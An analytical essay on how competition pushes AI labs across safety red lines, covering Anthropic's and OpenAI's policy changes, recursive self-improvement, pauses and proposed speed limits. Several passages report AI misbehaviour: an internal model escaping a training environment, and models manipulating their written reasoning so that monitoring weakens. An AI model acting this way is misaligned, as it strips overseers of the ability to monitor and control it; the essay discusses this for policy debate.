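Suppose scientists and governments draw a red line at a capability they consider too dangerous for anyone to build, and a careful lab accepts their judgement. The lab also believes that a careless rival would handle the capability worse than the lab itself would, so the outcome it fears most is the rival crossing the line first. It cannot see enough of the rival's research to rule this out, so it buys the chips, hires the people and does the groundwork that would let it cross quickly if it had to. The rival notices and does the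 same. Both labs now know roughly when they could cross, and crossing has become a step in their plans.

A small calculation shows where this turns. Let q be the chance that the rival crosses if the careful lab holds back. As before, Rr is the risk of catastrophe if the rival gets there first, and Rc is the risk if the careful lab does. Assume for simplicity that there is no risk if nobody crosses, and that whoever crosses first settles the matter. Holding back then carries a risk of q × Rr, and crossing carries a risk of Rc. Crossing looks safer when

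q > Rc ÷ Rr

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if the lab crosses (Rc) and 40% if it holds back and the rival crosses (Rr). The lab should then cross if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to do so. At first it puts that chance at 30%, so holding back carries a 12% risk. The lab holds back but prepares to cross, as insurance. The rival sees the preparations, and its chance of crossing rises to 60%. Holding back now carries a 24% risk, so the lab crosses. It estimated the rival's chance of crossing correctly both times, but the risk rose from 12% to 20% because it treated preparing as harmless.

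In this calculation, the lab's decision depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to cross and how much safer it believes itself to be, not on the overall size of the danger. If both risks were twice as high, the lab would still cross at a 50% chance that the rival would. A lab that thinks it is ten times safer than its rival will cross at a 10% chance. Campaigners for a red line usually try to show that a capability is more dangerous than people think, but that doesn't change the lab's decision here. Distrust is the main reason the lab crosses, as it was for the two labs that raced because they distrusted each other.

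Proof that rivals are holding back would lower q. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's research institute says it expects the company would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The essay also explains why nobody can yet offer that proof. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, they use general-purpose equipment, and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead. The parties would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Countries took decades to solve such problems for some weapons.

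### What Anthropic gave up in February 2026

Anthropic's safety policy is a real example of this reasoning. In May 2025 Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. A 2024 exception for cases where a rival was about to cross a threshold had already weakened the pledge, but it still depended mainly on the state of Anthropic's own models. As Williams and Freund describe the original commitment, Anthropic would pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability.

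The version of 24 February 2026 dropped this pledge. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research, which could make the world less safe. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for, so it gave up the pledge in anticipation of what rivals might do.

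Anthropic had other reasons for the rewrite too. It had hoped that a model reaching one of its thresholds would prompt governments and other developers to act together, but in its explanation of the rewrite it concedes that this mostly failed. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Meanwhile, the US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth. Some of the strictest safeguards may also be impossible for any company to achieve alone. RAND judged that security able to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

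The red line was meant to bring about a common rule, but models approached it before such a rule existed. Two weeks before rewriting its policy, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. That finding is unlikely to have prompted the change, because a policy this long takes more than two weeks to write, but Anthropic still withdrew its promise to pause at about the time it might have had to keep it.

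Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which means one that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. The version in force since 8 July 2026 sets out these commitments:

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will very soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
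| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk | To delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
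| A close competitor has weak protections, or nobody can tell | Nothing that requires a delay |

The last row is not in the policy, but it follows from the others. It describes the situation most like the present race, in which the leaders are close together and keep their best systems to themselves. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. Doubt about its rivals now releases it from the duty to delay, whereas the old policy treated doubt about its own model as a reason for caution.

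The most demanding of these promises commits Anthropic to delay when it has a clear lead, and so to use that lead for safety. A company racing for first place would do the opposite. But the promise lapses when a rival catches up, so a careless developer can end Anthropic's delay by moving faster, at the moment when the delay might matter most.

Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, and since April its policy has stated explicitly that it is free to do so. The company has also made it harder for itself to rely on the argument from competition in private. Suppose it judges that the industry's AI systems pose a high risk, but goes ahead partly because its own systems add little to a danger that others would create anyway. It must then report how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, and what it has done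 to encourage regulation. Both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, must approve the decision. A company that sincerely believes it must stay at the frontier ought to welcome these requirements, which would show outsiders more of its reasoning than the constitution's phrase "calculated bet" does.

### Critics and a defender

Chris Painter of METR read an early draft of the new policy. He told *TIME* that the change was understandable but a bad sign, because it suggested that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with what the models could do. He liked the emphasis on public reporting, but he worried that without thresholds that force a decision, the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

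Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic had broken promises that many people relied on for important decisions. He finds that the new policy's basic design principle is flexibility. His objection matters for the stay-at-the-frontier argument because some of those people may have joined or supported Anthropic on the understanding that it would stop at a known point. If a careful lab can withdraw such a promise when keeping it starts to hurt the lab, rivals will be less convinced by its next promise that it is holding back, and their estimate of q will rise. Williams and Freund, of the research organization GovAI, worried more that other companies would imitate the retreat.

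Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and pushed for the rewrite, defended it on the online forum LessWrong. He argued that a company should not bind itself to pause alone when it thinks this would do no good. Such a pledge also distorts judgement, because staff who expect the company to go ahead feel pressure to find that the model is below the threshold or that the safeguards are good enough. Anthropic similarly says that it could have made compliance easy by defining the next levels of safeguards loosely, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

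He is right that stating weak commitments honestly is better than interpreting strong ones dishonestly. But his defence also shows how weak the old red line was. It was supposed to hold even when keeping to it was hard, and the company concluded in advance that it would not. A pledge can also do some good before anyone tests it. While Anthropic's was in place, a rival that feared being overtaken had at least one public reason to think Anthropic might stop.

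### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, allows the company to lower its own safeguard requirements if another developer releases a system with "high" or "critical" capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model it judged to be a critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Under its earlier rules, it would not have released anything above medium risk.

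OpenAI's clause is harder to abuse because it depends on something a rival has already done, which outsiders can check, whereas uncertainty alone can end Anthropic's commitments to delay. But the reasoning behind OpenAI's clause rests on the assumption that a second dangerous model adds little to the danger of the first. This is plausible if both models would help the same criminals write the same malicious software, but much less plausible for loss of control, since each badly controlled system is a separate chance of disaster. And if every company adopted the clause, the least careful developer would set the standard for the industry, and the others would be only a little more careful.

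OpenAI still applies the framework. On 7 August 2026 it had early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the critical level for hacking, and it restricted work on Astra to more secure research environments. According to OpenAI, its Frontier Governance Framework, published this year, applies relevant parts of the same approach to the company's legal duties and covers loss of control. Those duties are harder to adjust than voluntary ones when a competitor misbehaves.

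In the 2025 editions of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind wrote that some precautions do society much less good unless they are widely used. It recommended these precautions to all developers, and said that its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

Each of these clauses is reasonable on its own, because a precaution that only one company takes may achieve little. But when three leading developers each make their caution depend on the others, the clauses are consistent with all of them holding back or none of them doing so, and nothing in the clauses moves the companies from one outcome to the other.

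### Recursive self-improvement

Of the proposed red lines, the argument most weakens the one against recursive self-improvement. The Beijing statement and the Global Call for AI Red Lines both proposed limits on it, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the Global Call. A year after the Global Call began, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI focuses its research on recursive self-improvement because "it is the only way to remain at the frontier".

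This does not outright contradict the Global Call, whose wording allows self-improvement that people authorize, since OpenAI wants people to stay involved in the process. Pachocki also immediately adds that greatly accelerating AI research may not be the right collective choice for researchers. He thinks no lab has solved alignment (getting AI to act as its makers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Few published statements show so clearly how fear becomes a reason to cross a red line, because he describes a company pursuing something he is not sure anyone should pursue in order to avoid falling behind.

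OpenAI monitors its models mainly by reading the reasoning they write out before answering. Pachocki reports that this is becoming less reliable because the models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. If such models also do the research on their successors, that research will move faster and people will be less able to monitor it. *When AI builds itself* warns that rare faults in today's models could also compound from one generation to the next, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. Amodei wrote in September that companies should pursue such automated research "very carefully, if at all".

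Both companies have published figures on how far it has gone:

| Company and measure | Result | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: share of new code written by Claude, May 2026 | More than 80%, up from a few per cent in early 2025 | Says little about who chose what to build |
| Anthropic: code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times the 2024 level | Measures quantity, and overstates the gain in productivity |
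| Anthropic: staff estimates of their own output with Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 4 times as much (median of 130) | People tend to overestimate such gains |
| Anthropic: speed-up of code that trains a small model, April 2026 | About 52 times, against 3 times a year earlier | People set the goal and the measure of success |
| OpenAI: work by agents per day of human work, mid-August 2026 | 3.1 working days | Counts running time, not results |
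| OpenAI: successful agent tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours, over six months | More than half needed a person to step in | Shows how much steering agents still need |

These numbers measure activity better than progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) warns that the overall pace of research will probably rise more slowly than they do, because the parts that are hardest to automate become the new bottlenecks. Agents at OpenAI still do very little high-level planning. In one of the few direct tests of judgement, Anthropic asked its models what to do next at 129 points where a researcher had taken an unproductive path. Another model, given the outcome of each session, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion over the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

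In another experiment, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Even so, the result shows why safety researchers want this capability as much as anyone.

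OpenAI's main reason for continuing is that an automated researcher could also do safety research and help build defences against dangerous AI agents. Pachocki thinks the need for defence is the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models, though he warns against making it an excuse for recklessness. But the lab would be relying on the dangerous capability to make that capability safe. Anthropic anticipates in its policy that, once AI can do this, AI systems may do much of the research behind risk assessments and may be good enough at deception that people should treat key evidence as suspect. Automated safety research helps only if people can check it, and OpenAI says it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement.

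Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had, by its own measurements, reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under direction. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In its 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, it listed fully automated AI research as a critical capability and said it would halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. The 2028 system would work under human supervision, so the two descriptions don't match exactly. But a company that has set a date for approaching a red line will find it hard to stop there.

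### A line that is hard to see

The red line on recursive self-improvement is also easy to cross by degrees, because no single act counts as starting it. Anthropic has rewritten its threshold several times. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers for no more than five times their cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI makes two years' worth of progress in one, automation is plausibly a large part of the reason, and progress looks set to accelerate further. If AI would normally improve 9-fold in a year, by a measure that combines computing power and efficiency, it would have to improve about 81-fold.

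In July Anthropic clarified that it would not count the threshold as crossed if progress stays steady or slows, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. It reasons that if other factors are holding progress back, the steady trend may continue. But a chip shortage could hide a great deal of automation, and progress could jump when the shortage ended. The company would still have to watch for models that could replace its researchers outright.

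The wording matters more here than for most red lines because both commitments to delay depend on it. Neither applies until Anthropic decides that it or a rival has reached the threshold, or soon will. Anthropic also says that automation would make progress compound even if people still chose the problems, because each researcher could direct far more work.

Amodei now wants the law to set the red line. In November he proposed speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic adopted a short waiting period of its own as a first step. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he also called for government to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Anthropic had withdrawn a similar promise about its own models nine months earlier.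 The two positions are consistent if the obstacle was always that rivals would not be bound. A law that bound every American lab would lower each one's estimate of q, but it would not change the fear of Chinese developers.

### The Pentagon's terms

In the same week that it dropped its pledge to pause, Anthropic kept two other limits despite pressure from the US government. The Department of War wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and on 26 February 2026 Amodei publicly refused to give way. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers tied to foreign adversaries.

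OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours. It said the deal ruled out the same two uses, along with high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. But the contract language it published allowed all lawful purposes. It barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy required human control, so the department could loosen the limit by changing its policy. OpenAI relied partly on practical controls, running the models only in the cloud, keeping its own safety systems in place and involving its own cleared staff. After an outcry, Altman admitted the deal had looked opportunistic and sloppy, and the company added wording against intentional surveillance of Americans.

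Anthropic stepped back, and a competitor took its place the same day on looser terms, which supports the counterfactual premise. Someone who applied the stay-at-the-frontier argument mechanically would say that Anthropic should have signed, because the supplier would then have been the company with more scruples. Like Williams's George, Anthropic declined a job that somebody else was ready to do.

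The argument is much weaker for government surveillance than for self-improvement, because being first protects no one. The earlier calculation assumed that the first lab to cross the line determines the outcome. A lab that builds a self-improving system first might use its lead to keep a careless rival from doing harm, but a lab that helps a government watch its citizens doesn't stop anyone else from doing the same. It has done the harm itself, and a second supplier could add to it. At most, the lab could hope to do the surveillance less thoroughly or to object from the inside, which is the slow-working scientist's defence that Glover thought would require constant deception.

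Some limits on use are more vulnerable to the argument than others. Amodei treated mass domestic surveillance as incompatible with democratic values, which no rival's conduct would change. He objected to fully autonomous weapons partly because he thought today's AI was too unreliable to control them, but he allowed that they might prove critical to national defence. If models become reliable and an adversary fields such weapons, the geopolitical version of the argument will put pressure on that limit, as it now does on limits to self-improvement.

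The test, then, is whether crossing first would keep someone worse from doing the damage:

| Red line | Could crossing first prevent the harm? | Pressure from the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | Possibly, if the lead lasts and the system stays under control | Strong |
| AI able to carry out serious cyberattacks | Partly, if defenders use it to repair software before others catch up | Strong on building it, weaker on releasing it |
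| Fully autonomous weapons | Possibly, if they deter an adversary that has them | Growing with reliability |
| Help for the public with weapons of mass destruction | No, since an earlier release only arms people sooner | Weak |
| Mass surveillance of a country's own citizens | No, since the use is the harm | Weak, apart from the lure of the contract |

In the case of cyberattacks, the argument can lead a careful lab across a red line in two stages. The lab first builds a powerful hacking model, with good reason, because defenders benefit from having one before criminals do. It has no similar reason to sell the model to everyone, but a company that has paid to train a model will want customers for it, and if a rival releases something comparable, a competitor clause may let the company do the same.

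### If whoever crosses first may lose control

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman challenge the argument where it looks strongest, in a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence. They argue that the assumptions that motivate such a race also make it self-defeating.

A state has reason to race if it thinks superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage. But if that is true, its rival has an equally strong reason to sabotage or attack the project before it succeeds, so racing raises the risk of war. A system able to overpower a rival great power might also be able to overpower the people who built it, and haste makes losing control more likely. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could escape the checks of their own democracy. Each of these dangers grows with the size of the advantage at stake. Someone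 who thinks superintelligence would be too weak to threaten its makers has less to fear, but also much less reason to race.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back if the other does, and races only because it doubts the other will. If they are right, better verification could be enough to stop the race, since neither side would want to cheat.

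Their argument is about states, but the point about control applies equally to companies. Being first protects against catastrophe only to the extent that the lab can control what it builds. In the calculation above, a lab crosses when q is greater than Rc ÷ Rr. If a self-improving system would escape whoever built it, Rc is nearly as large as Rr. Suppose the rival's system carries a 40% risk and the careful lab's carries 36%. The lab should then cross only if it is more than 90% sure that the rival will. If the two risks are equal, crossing first never lowers the total risk, because at best the lab replaces the rival's risk with an equal one of its own.

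Amodei answers in his November essay that the chance of disaster is not fixed, rejecting the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice." He writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks they can make the risks very small with the right choices. A system built that way could also help defend everyone against one built carelessly.

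If he is right, Rc could be far below Rr, and Katzke and Futerman's argument would be much weaker. His reply works well for misuse, since developers already know how to block many harmful requests, and some do it much better than others. The companies' own statements weaken his reply for loss of control over self-improving systems. OpenAI does not know how to reach self-improvement safely, and Anthropic says it cannot guarantee the safety of AI this advanced on its own. A careful lab may well build such a system more safely than a careless one, but so far neither company has shown that the difference would be large.

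The reply also depends on how much time the lab has. Suppose a lab could reduce its own risk of catastrophe to 10% by working without hurry, while its rival's stayed at 40%. It would then have a case for crossing the red line if it thought the rival was more than 25% likely to cross. But if the lab had to rush to get there first, and this raised its own risk to 30%, the rival would have to be more than 75% likely to cross. The argument relies on the lab both building carefully and arriving early, and in a close race it may have to choose between them. Amodei accepts that good steering alone is not enough and that the industry must also slow down.

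Katzke and Futerman's argument does not cover the case where a lab is certain that a careless rival will cross. Then even a small difference in care would favour going first, as long as the lab's own crossing kept the rival from building a dangerous system later. But it is hard for a lab to be honest with itself about that certainty. If it has spent years preparing to cross, it has helped to make its rival more likely to cross, and it will see plenty of evidence that the rival will.

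## When a lab slows down before its rivals do

Anthropic and OpenAI have both slowed down, mostly in 2026, while their rivals kept going. A developer that strictly followed the stay-at-the-frontier argument would never do this.

| Company and date | What it held back | For how long | Stated reason | What rivals did meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | Release of the first Claude | About six months | Partly, doubts about starting a race | OpenAI released ChatGPT |
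| Anthropic, April 2026 | General release of Claude Mythos Preview | From its launch | Its skill at finding software flaws | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a similar jump that month |
| OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Part of its training | Two weeks, and longer for its largest run | The attack on Hugging Face, and signs that its Astra model was a dangerous hacker | Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and testing of its most capable models | From late September | An agent's escape from a training environment | Anthropic delayed a training run in November, for other reasons |
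| Anthropic, November 2026 | Start of its next large training run | At least six weeks | Time to improve security and alignment | OpenAI proposed common limits |

### What the labs gave up

Anthropic held back the first Claude after building it, so it delayed a product rather than its research. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and started the commercial race that Anthropic had been reluctant to start. Anthropic's six months of restraint had postponed that race by a few months at most. Claude followed in March 2023, after Anthropic had lost the chance to be first with a popular chatbot.

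Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview because it considered the model too good at finding software vulnerabilities, according to Scientific American. The decision meant giving up sales, but it gave defenders some time to repair their systems. Anthropic's staff, however, were already using the model in March, before the public had heard of it. Withholding a model from customers does little to slow a lab that can still use it to build the next one.

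OpenAI's summer pause went further because it affected training. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters until it had checked each kind of work. For the models it meant to release, it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this kind of training, a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that on 18 August the company's largest planned training run was still on hold, along with a significant amount of work on Astra. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and work on products continued.

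OpenAI wrote that the new security measures had brought great cost and delays to its frontier research. It said its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored. A lab could otherwise use that computing power for research.

Despite the pause, OpenAI had launched Astra by 11 September, within five weeks of first finding that its hacking ability might be critical. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that demand then strained the company's computers so badly that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. That freeze shouldn't count as restraint, because it came from a shortage of capacity.

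TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that another internal model had escaped from a restricted training environment on 20 September, and OpenAI paused again. The company later said this had come "at a real competitive cost" (quoted by Constantin).

OpenAI's pauses are weak evidence that a lab will sacrifice its position for safety. Both times, its containment had just failed, and a company has selfish reasons to stop and repair that failure because another escape could bring lawsuits, new laws or the loss of customers.

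Anthropic's recent delay is a better test. The company moved the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January, and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by then. Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. Anthropic also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). More than 100 employees are moving to safety and security work, and the company says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. But its smaller research projects continue, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026).

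Ortutay reported that Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. By his figures, the delay could use up half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. That would be a significant sacrifice, but Anthropic would still be close to the frontier.

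Anthropic's shares rose almost 16%, to $106.45, on the day it announced a six-week delay to a training run. Technology stocks were recovering and the company was joining a major share index, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay. But it suggests that a listed company can postpone a training run that long without an immediate financial penalty.

The strictest form of the prediction, that no lab will slow down alone, is therefore wrong. The record fits a looser form, that a lab will slow down alone but only for as long as it can expect to stay near the frontier. No company has yet accepted a delay that would probably make it lose its place there.

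### A waiting period

On 30 November Amodei and the leaders of OpenAI each proposed limits that would bind all frontier developers. Amodei's essay outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. They would also have to disclose serious incidents. The government could block a model's training, internal use or public release if the risk was unacceptable.

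The speed limit, the newest part, would require a developer that had trained a significantly more capable model to wait before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, which a regulator could extend substantially. He treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, AI models help with routine jobs such as filtering data, as they have for years. At the other, a model builds its successor without any human involvement or understanding, and the successor builds the next model. A waiting period lets a legislator slow this process without deciding exactly where it becomes dangerous.

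As an invented example, suppose each new model makes research 20% faster than the previous one did. During a 60-day wait, researchers using the older model do work that would have taken 50 days with the new one, so the wait sets them back 10 days. If the new model would have doubled their speed, the wait sets them back 30 days. A fixed waiting period therefore has little effect while AI contributes little to research and a much larger effect when progress starts to accelerate uncontrollably, which is why Amodei compares it to a control rod in a reactor.

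Anthropic is trying a version of this on its own. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving capabilities. It may use the model for safety research immediately if it considers the model safe for internal use. In the first example above, a 14-day wait would set the lab back a little over two days.

Both versions leave the developer some leeway. Someone has to decide whether a model is "significantly" more capable, and a company could release improvements in steps too small to qualify. Safety and capability research also overlap, since a model that can debug a safety experiment can also debug capability experiments. Evaluators inside the company could check how staff use a new model during the wait, which is one reason Amodei's five proposals work better together than separately.

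### A ceiling on capability

OpenAI proposed limiting how capable AI becomes rather than how fast it advances. In their statement, Altman and Brockman ask the labs to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limit would rise as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

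OpenAI wants to measure capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability the model gave to each word or word fragment that actually came next, perplexity is

e^(average of −ln p)

A model has a perplexity of 10 if it always gives the correct next fragment a one-in-ten chance, and 5 if it always gives it a one-in-five chance, so lower scores are better. According to Constantin, OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". Pachocki suggested it the week before and published the company's own scores.

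Developers can measure perplexity throughout training, before a model can do much harm, but their scores are comparable only if they use the same hidden text and divide it up the same way. Perplexity may also miss what reinforcement learning adds, because a model can become much better at hacking or planning without becoming much better at predicting text. And even small language models predict text better than people do, so perplexity alone cannot show how far a model's general abilities exceed ours.

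OpenAI argues for common rules on the grounds that cautious labs would fall behind without them. The stay-at-the-frontier argument rests on the same fear of less careful competitors, but OpenAI uses it here as a reason to restrain every lab. Altman and Brockman also write that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control by building it, and that every frontier lab should be willing to promise the same. They do not say where the first threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. The promise also leaves open what OpenAI would do if a rival refused to make it, which is the situation that has so far led careful labs to keep going.

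Unlike a pause that stopped everyone at once, the two proposals would give followers time to catch up. A waiting period mainly binds the companies with the most capable models, and a ceiling stops the leader first. Those who want a careful lab to have a long lead might object, but a shorter lead would also make being first less valuable and so reduce the pressure to hurry.

### How much time these steps would buy

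Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Two groups used a model by the AI Futures Project to estimate how much of that time his proposals would provide.

| Step | Status | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Starting one large training run six weeks late | Under way at Anthropic | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| Waiting 14 days with each new model | Experiment at Anthropic | Full automation of AI research about 2 weeks later, superintelligence 37 days later |
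| Waiting 60 to 90 days with each new model | Proposed law | Full automation of AI research about 2 months later, superintelligence 126 days later with a 60-day wait |

The figures for superintelligence come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). The wait causes little delay because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Even repeating the wait for every new model delays superintelligence by only two to three times the length of a single wait.

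The other estimates are medians from Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project. Lifland stresses that they are highly uncertain. He generously assumes that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. He also thinks the model slightly understates the effect of the six-week delay. Still, the effect is plausibly small because research continues during the delay, so the run that starts in January can use better methods than the one planned for November.

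Both groups rely on the same model, so their agreement is weak evidence that it is right. They also disagree with Amodei about much more than the model's output. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is far shorter, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard for an international deal. If China proved determined to race regardless, he would want America to resume research as slowly as it could without losing. He still welcomes Anthropic's 14 days, partly because they give the company practice.

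Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much less forgiving. In September he compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop. After reading the new essay, he changed the 50 to 85. He assumes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude lie between the start of runaway self-improvement and the point of greatest danger. Even if each 14-day wait delayed everything by its full length, the total delay would be 84 days.

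The gap between 14 days and 60 shows how much competition matters to a company that wants to go slower. Amodei believes the longer wait is the right starting point, but he has adopted the shorter one. He says Anthropic may extend it, and that even a short wait keeps a new model from starting on its successor immediately. The gap is roughly what one would expect if a lab regards 60 days as safe for a whole industry but too damaging to its own competitive position if it waits alone. Gan estimates that one lab's restraint achieves less than a third of what the same limit would achieve if it bound everyone. That gives Anthropic another reason to want a law, but not a reason to stop at 14 days.

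### Offers that depend on rivals

In September Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary safety pause with its rivals, according to Siddiqui, who cites a Bloomberg report. He said this just before Amodei published his first essay on pacing. Anthropic's research institute had already said it expected the company to slow down if other frontier developers verifiably did the same.

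If OpenAI promises to slow down when Anthropic does, and Anthropic promises to slow down when OpenAI does, both could easily carry on without breaking their promises. To start a pause, they would need a common date or an agreement that takes effect once every named company has signed.

They would also have to name the companies that must join. An offer to pause only if every frontier developer does, including those in China, is easy to make because they will probably never all agree. A pause that required only OpenAI and Anthropic to agree would be far more likely, but Google, Meta and xAI could use it to catch up. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that there was no chance of a slowdown even without considering China, since "Elon Musk would never slow down". Musk has praised Amodei's September essay, but that doesn't commit xAI to slowing down.

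A workable offer to slow down could take effect in stages. Two companies might slow down for 60 days as soon as both signed, then extend the slowdown only if a third joined. Each would risk a known amount of its lead, and the third would have a reason to join before the 60 days ended.

The companies would also have to agree on what counts as slowing down. OpenAI kept smaller training runs going while its largest one was on hold, and Anthropic is continuing its smaller research projects. A rival could not tell from the announcements alone how much either company had slowed. It would need to know how much computing power each company was using for capability research, whether the company had moved work between training runs, and whether its staff were using unreleased models to speed up the next generation.

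Evaluators who work inside the labs could see some of this. METR, which works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, could in principle tell each company whether the other was complying, without revealing the other's secrets. But OpenAI would first have to give METR access as broad as Anthropic does.

### The Accord and the law

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from September 2026, is the nearest thing to a common rule that American developers have accepted. Its signatories, including Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to outside audits or evaluations, but it sets no penalties and no limit on how fast companies develop AI. A company could therefore speed up while meeting every commitment in it. The audits might still help later, because enforcing a speed limit would require inspectors, and the signatories have already agreed in principle to admit them.

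Labs that wanted to go beyond the Accord by themselves would run into antitrust law. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. American law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay better products looks much like one. A safety motive may not protect the labs. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional rule that stopped engineers from bidding against each other on price, although the engineers argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court said this argument was an attack on competition itself, and that whether to limit competition was for Congress to decide.

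Even a public offer to slow down carries some antitrust risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, for using a call with investors to propose an end to a price war with its only rival. Offering to slow down for safety is quite different from proposing to end a price war, but the two are similar enough to concern an AI company's lawyers.

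A lab can legally slow down alone, but that achieves the least. A firm agreement among several labs would achieve more but carries the most antitrust risk. The government could remove that risk by ordering every developer to wait, because the companies would then be obeying a rule rather than making a deal. Congress could also exempt safety agreements from antitrust law.

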